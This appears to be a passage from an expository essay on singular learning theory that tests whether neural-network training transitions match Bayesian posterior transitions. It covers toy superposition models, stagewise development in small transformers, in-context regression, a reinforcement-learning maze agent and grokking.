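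This seriously limits what the hypothesis can explain. Someone training the toy model mostly wants to know whether a run at a pentagon will improve, but the run stays there even as the posterior favours the hexagon more strongly with more data. The hypothesis also doesn't predict which minimum a seed will reach. One of the 30 seeds ended at 4-, with three features reconstructed, while others ended at a pentagon, and both are consistent with the hypothesis. Counting the live units at the start gave the right ending for all eight documented runs without using the posterior.

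The jump from 5 to 5+ has the opposite problem. It occurs in training, but at its critical sample size the hexagon has more than 100 million times the posterior weight of either 5 or 5+. The jump still counts as having an antecedent because Chen and colleagues usually mean a local transition, in which two regions swap places in the ranking, however little probability they hold. It would fail the test if the hypothesis required a global transition, in which the top-ranked region changes.

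### Does a sudden drop deserve the name?

Some researchers object to calling these drops phase transitions. In physics, the term implies that a change in some condition has given a different state the lowest free energy. An S-shaped loss curve is not evidence of that, because it can also arise when two parameters multiply each other and each grows slowly until the other is large. The toy model uses W both to encode and to decode, so even a single weight is multiplied by itself and has the same effect.

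Posterior transitions and training transitions are different concepts, and only the first comes from physics. If we treat nL as an energy, the posterior has the same form as the distribution of a physical system over its states, so a posterior transition is a phase transition in the ordinary sense. A training transition is a concept from dynamical systems theory, in which a moving point passes from the neighbourhood of one critical point to that of another. Both involve the same critical points, so one can ask whether a particular training transition has a posterior counterpart. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that the two kinds of transition need not be related.

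This answers the complaint about the word, but the objection has a further consequence. The single-weight model, with loss (1 − w²)²/3, has a training transition and no posterior transition. A run that starts near w = 0 waits at a loss of 1/3, then drops to zero as w approaches 1 or −1. The starting point is a critical point, so the definition of a training transition applies. Now take two regions:

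- |w| below 0.5, which has a prior probability of 38 per cent under a standard normal prior
- |w| between 0.5 and 1.3, which has a prior probability of 42 per cent

The second region starts with more posterior probability than the first. Each data point widens the gap, because every setting in the second region has a lower loss than every setting in the first. The posterior therefore never switches from one to the other. This counterexample is new, and it depends on the prior, since a narrower one would initially give the region around zero more probability.

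A defender could exclude this case by requiring the run to start at a local minimum. The theory already assumes this, because the free-energy formula describes a region by the point where its loss is lowest, and w = 0 is a local maximum. But the restricted hypothesis would also leave out the saddle-to-saddle jumps that produce many of the best-understood loss staircases. Gradient descent with small steps needs noise to leave a local minimum but not to leave a saddle. It is unclear which of the toy model's eight jumps the hypothesis would still cover, because the ordinary curvature test fails at squares.

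### Free energy and waiting times

A stronger theory would predict how long a run trains before it jumps. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tests such a rule from chemistry, in which this time depends exponentially on the change in free energy.

The first test used grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples early and much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. Of 500 small networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 grokked. The paper calls the trend in their waiting times consistent with the rule, but the fit was poor.

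The second test used 60 toy models of superposition. A drop counted as a transition if the smoothed loss fell by at least a tenth of its total fall over training. The trend was in the opposite direction, and using a cruder method to identify the drops reversed it, so the paper calls the result inconclusive. Matching each plateau to the exact loss levels of the polygons, where those are known, would remove much of this ambiguity.

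Even a clean experiment might fail to support the rule. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the starting materials and the products. The difference in free energy between two arrangements doesn't give the height of the barrier between them. The paper lists a method for estimating such barriers as future work.

### Stages in small transformers

Outside the toy model, researchers have mostly estimated λ along training runs and looked for the expected pattern, without sampling the posterior to check whether it switches. Their results are therefore evidence about the first condition of the test, and only indirectly about the hypothesis.

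For *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict text. The other had about 50,000 and learned in-context linear regression, where the network has to work out a hidden linear rule from several worked examples in its input and apply it to a new case.

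They divided each run into five stages at the points where the estimated λ levelled off, then looked for changes in the networks' behavior. In its first 900 steps, the language model learned which token tends to follow which. It then learned common longer phrases. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, a pair of mechanisms that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The regression model first learned the best prediction that ignores the examples, then learned to use them.

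Most of the stages coincided with a recognizable change of this kind, so the estimate of λ detects real developments. This doesn't show that λ jumps whenever the loss does, because Hoogland and colleagues used λ to set the boundaries between stages. They also expect changes in larger models to be more gradual than in the toy model.

The estimate of λ fell during three of the stages. One was the language model's third stage, when the first half of the induction circuit began to form. The other two were the regression model's third and fourth stages, from step 40,000 to step 320,000. During those two stages, many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero, so the output no longer depended on many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall in λ.

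The regression model's performance on typical inputs was still improving during these stages. If loss and λ both fall and the constants are equal, the later region has the higher posterior weight at every sample size, so there is no posterior transition between the two. These stages are gradual, so they may not count as training transitions. But a theory in which learning always moves towards higher complexity doesn't describe them. Hoogland and colleagues note that lowering λ at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but they call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

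### A solution that appears and then disappears

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) provides a more demanding test, because its explanation has to account for how training changes as the experimenters vary the data. The networks again learned in-context regression, but the hidden rules came from a fixed list of M. A network can either use ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule, or memorize the list and identify which rule applies. Memorizing gives a lower loss on the training distribution but fails on new rules.

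The paper's explanation uses the same trade-off as the toy model and distinguishes cases by the length of the list.

1. With a short list, memorizing has both a lower loss and a lower λ, so training should go straight to it.
2. With a list of intermediate length, memorizing has a lower loss but a higher λ, so training should approach ridge regression first and abandon it later.
3. With a long list, memorizing has only a slightly lower loss and a much higher λ, so training should reach ridge regression and stay there for a long time.

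The networks followed this pattern. For lists of 16 to 128 rules, the error on new rules fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the networks specialized. With 362 rules or more, the networks stayed close to ridge regression. The estimated λ of the memorizing networks increased with the list length M and passed that of ridge regression at about the length where this fall and rise first appeared.

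This is better evidence than another rise in λ, since the theory accounts for a detour that appears only for some values of M. But the λ values come from fully trained networks, so the value for ridge regression comes from runs with long lists, not from when an intermediate run passed close to that solution. The λ of the memorizing networks also stopped rising above M = 32, which the authors did not expect. They also assume that the constants cancel, which is not safe even for two polygons.

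The long lists are also a problem. In the Bayesian theory, memorizing always replaces ridge regression eventually, because it has a lower loss and the loss term grows faster than the λ term. But above a threshold length, the trained networks never left ridge regression. They may have lacked the capacity to memorize so many rules, or they may have needed more training. Or training may follow a different principle from the posterior, as it does when a run stays at a pentagon. The paper's analysis doesn't determine which explanation is right.

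*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the same approach to derive a different prediction. It treats the path of training as if it were an idealized Bayesian process, which implies that a training example's influence on the network's behaviour should change over time and peak at transitions. Such predictions are useful because they don't obviously follow from the general expectation that complexity rises.

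### Reinforcement learning and grokking

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the formula to agents that learn from rewards. Regret, the gap between the agent's average reward and the best possible one, replaces the loss. In the experiment, a simulated mouse had to find cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner. The mouse first learned to go up or left at random, then to head for the corner and pick up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese.

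Across 25 seeds, the estimates of λ in these phases averaged 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The differences between phases are large compared with the spread between seeds. Regret fell sharply at each change of phase. These rises in estimated λ are much more convincing than a rise of 0.07 between two squares because they are so much larger, though they still test only the condition that many theories share.

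Within the last phase, the estimate of λ drifted down in every run while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The paper interprets this as the network finding a simpler way to represent the same policy. A fall in λ at nearly constant regret lowers the free energy, so it fits the formula, but it is not the upward step that the hypothesis predicts. The paper describes the exact relation between the posterior and the outcome of training as an open problem.

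Grokking goes from higher λ to lower λ, which is the reverse of the usual direction. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies it in two-layer networks that learn addition modulo a prime. The memorizing solution and the general one both have a training loss near zero, and the general one has the lower λ. With equal losses and equal constants, the posterior puts more weight on the general solution at every sample size, yet the network memorizes first and may take a very long time to reach the general solution.

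The hypothesis could still hold here because of the constants. If the general solution starts with less prior weight, the posterior switches to it when log n equals the difference in the constants divided by the fall in λ. For example, a difference of 5 and a fall of 1 would put the switch at about n = 148. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* also mentions that lower-order terms could account for grokking. But if unknown constants can supply an antecedent whenever λ falls, a fall in λ no longer refutes the hypothesis, and the test is much weaker unless someone measures the constants independently.

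Cullen and colleagues are more cautious and do not equate sample size with training time. They use λ to study which solution has more posterior probability, and treat when training moves between solutions as a separate question about optimization. They still see a reason to expect some connection, because gradient descent with constant noise can often approximately sample from a version of the posterior. This argument is weakest when a high barrier separates two solutions, because the noise then rarely carries a run across it.
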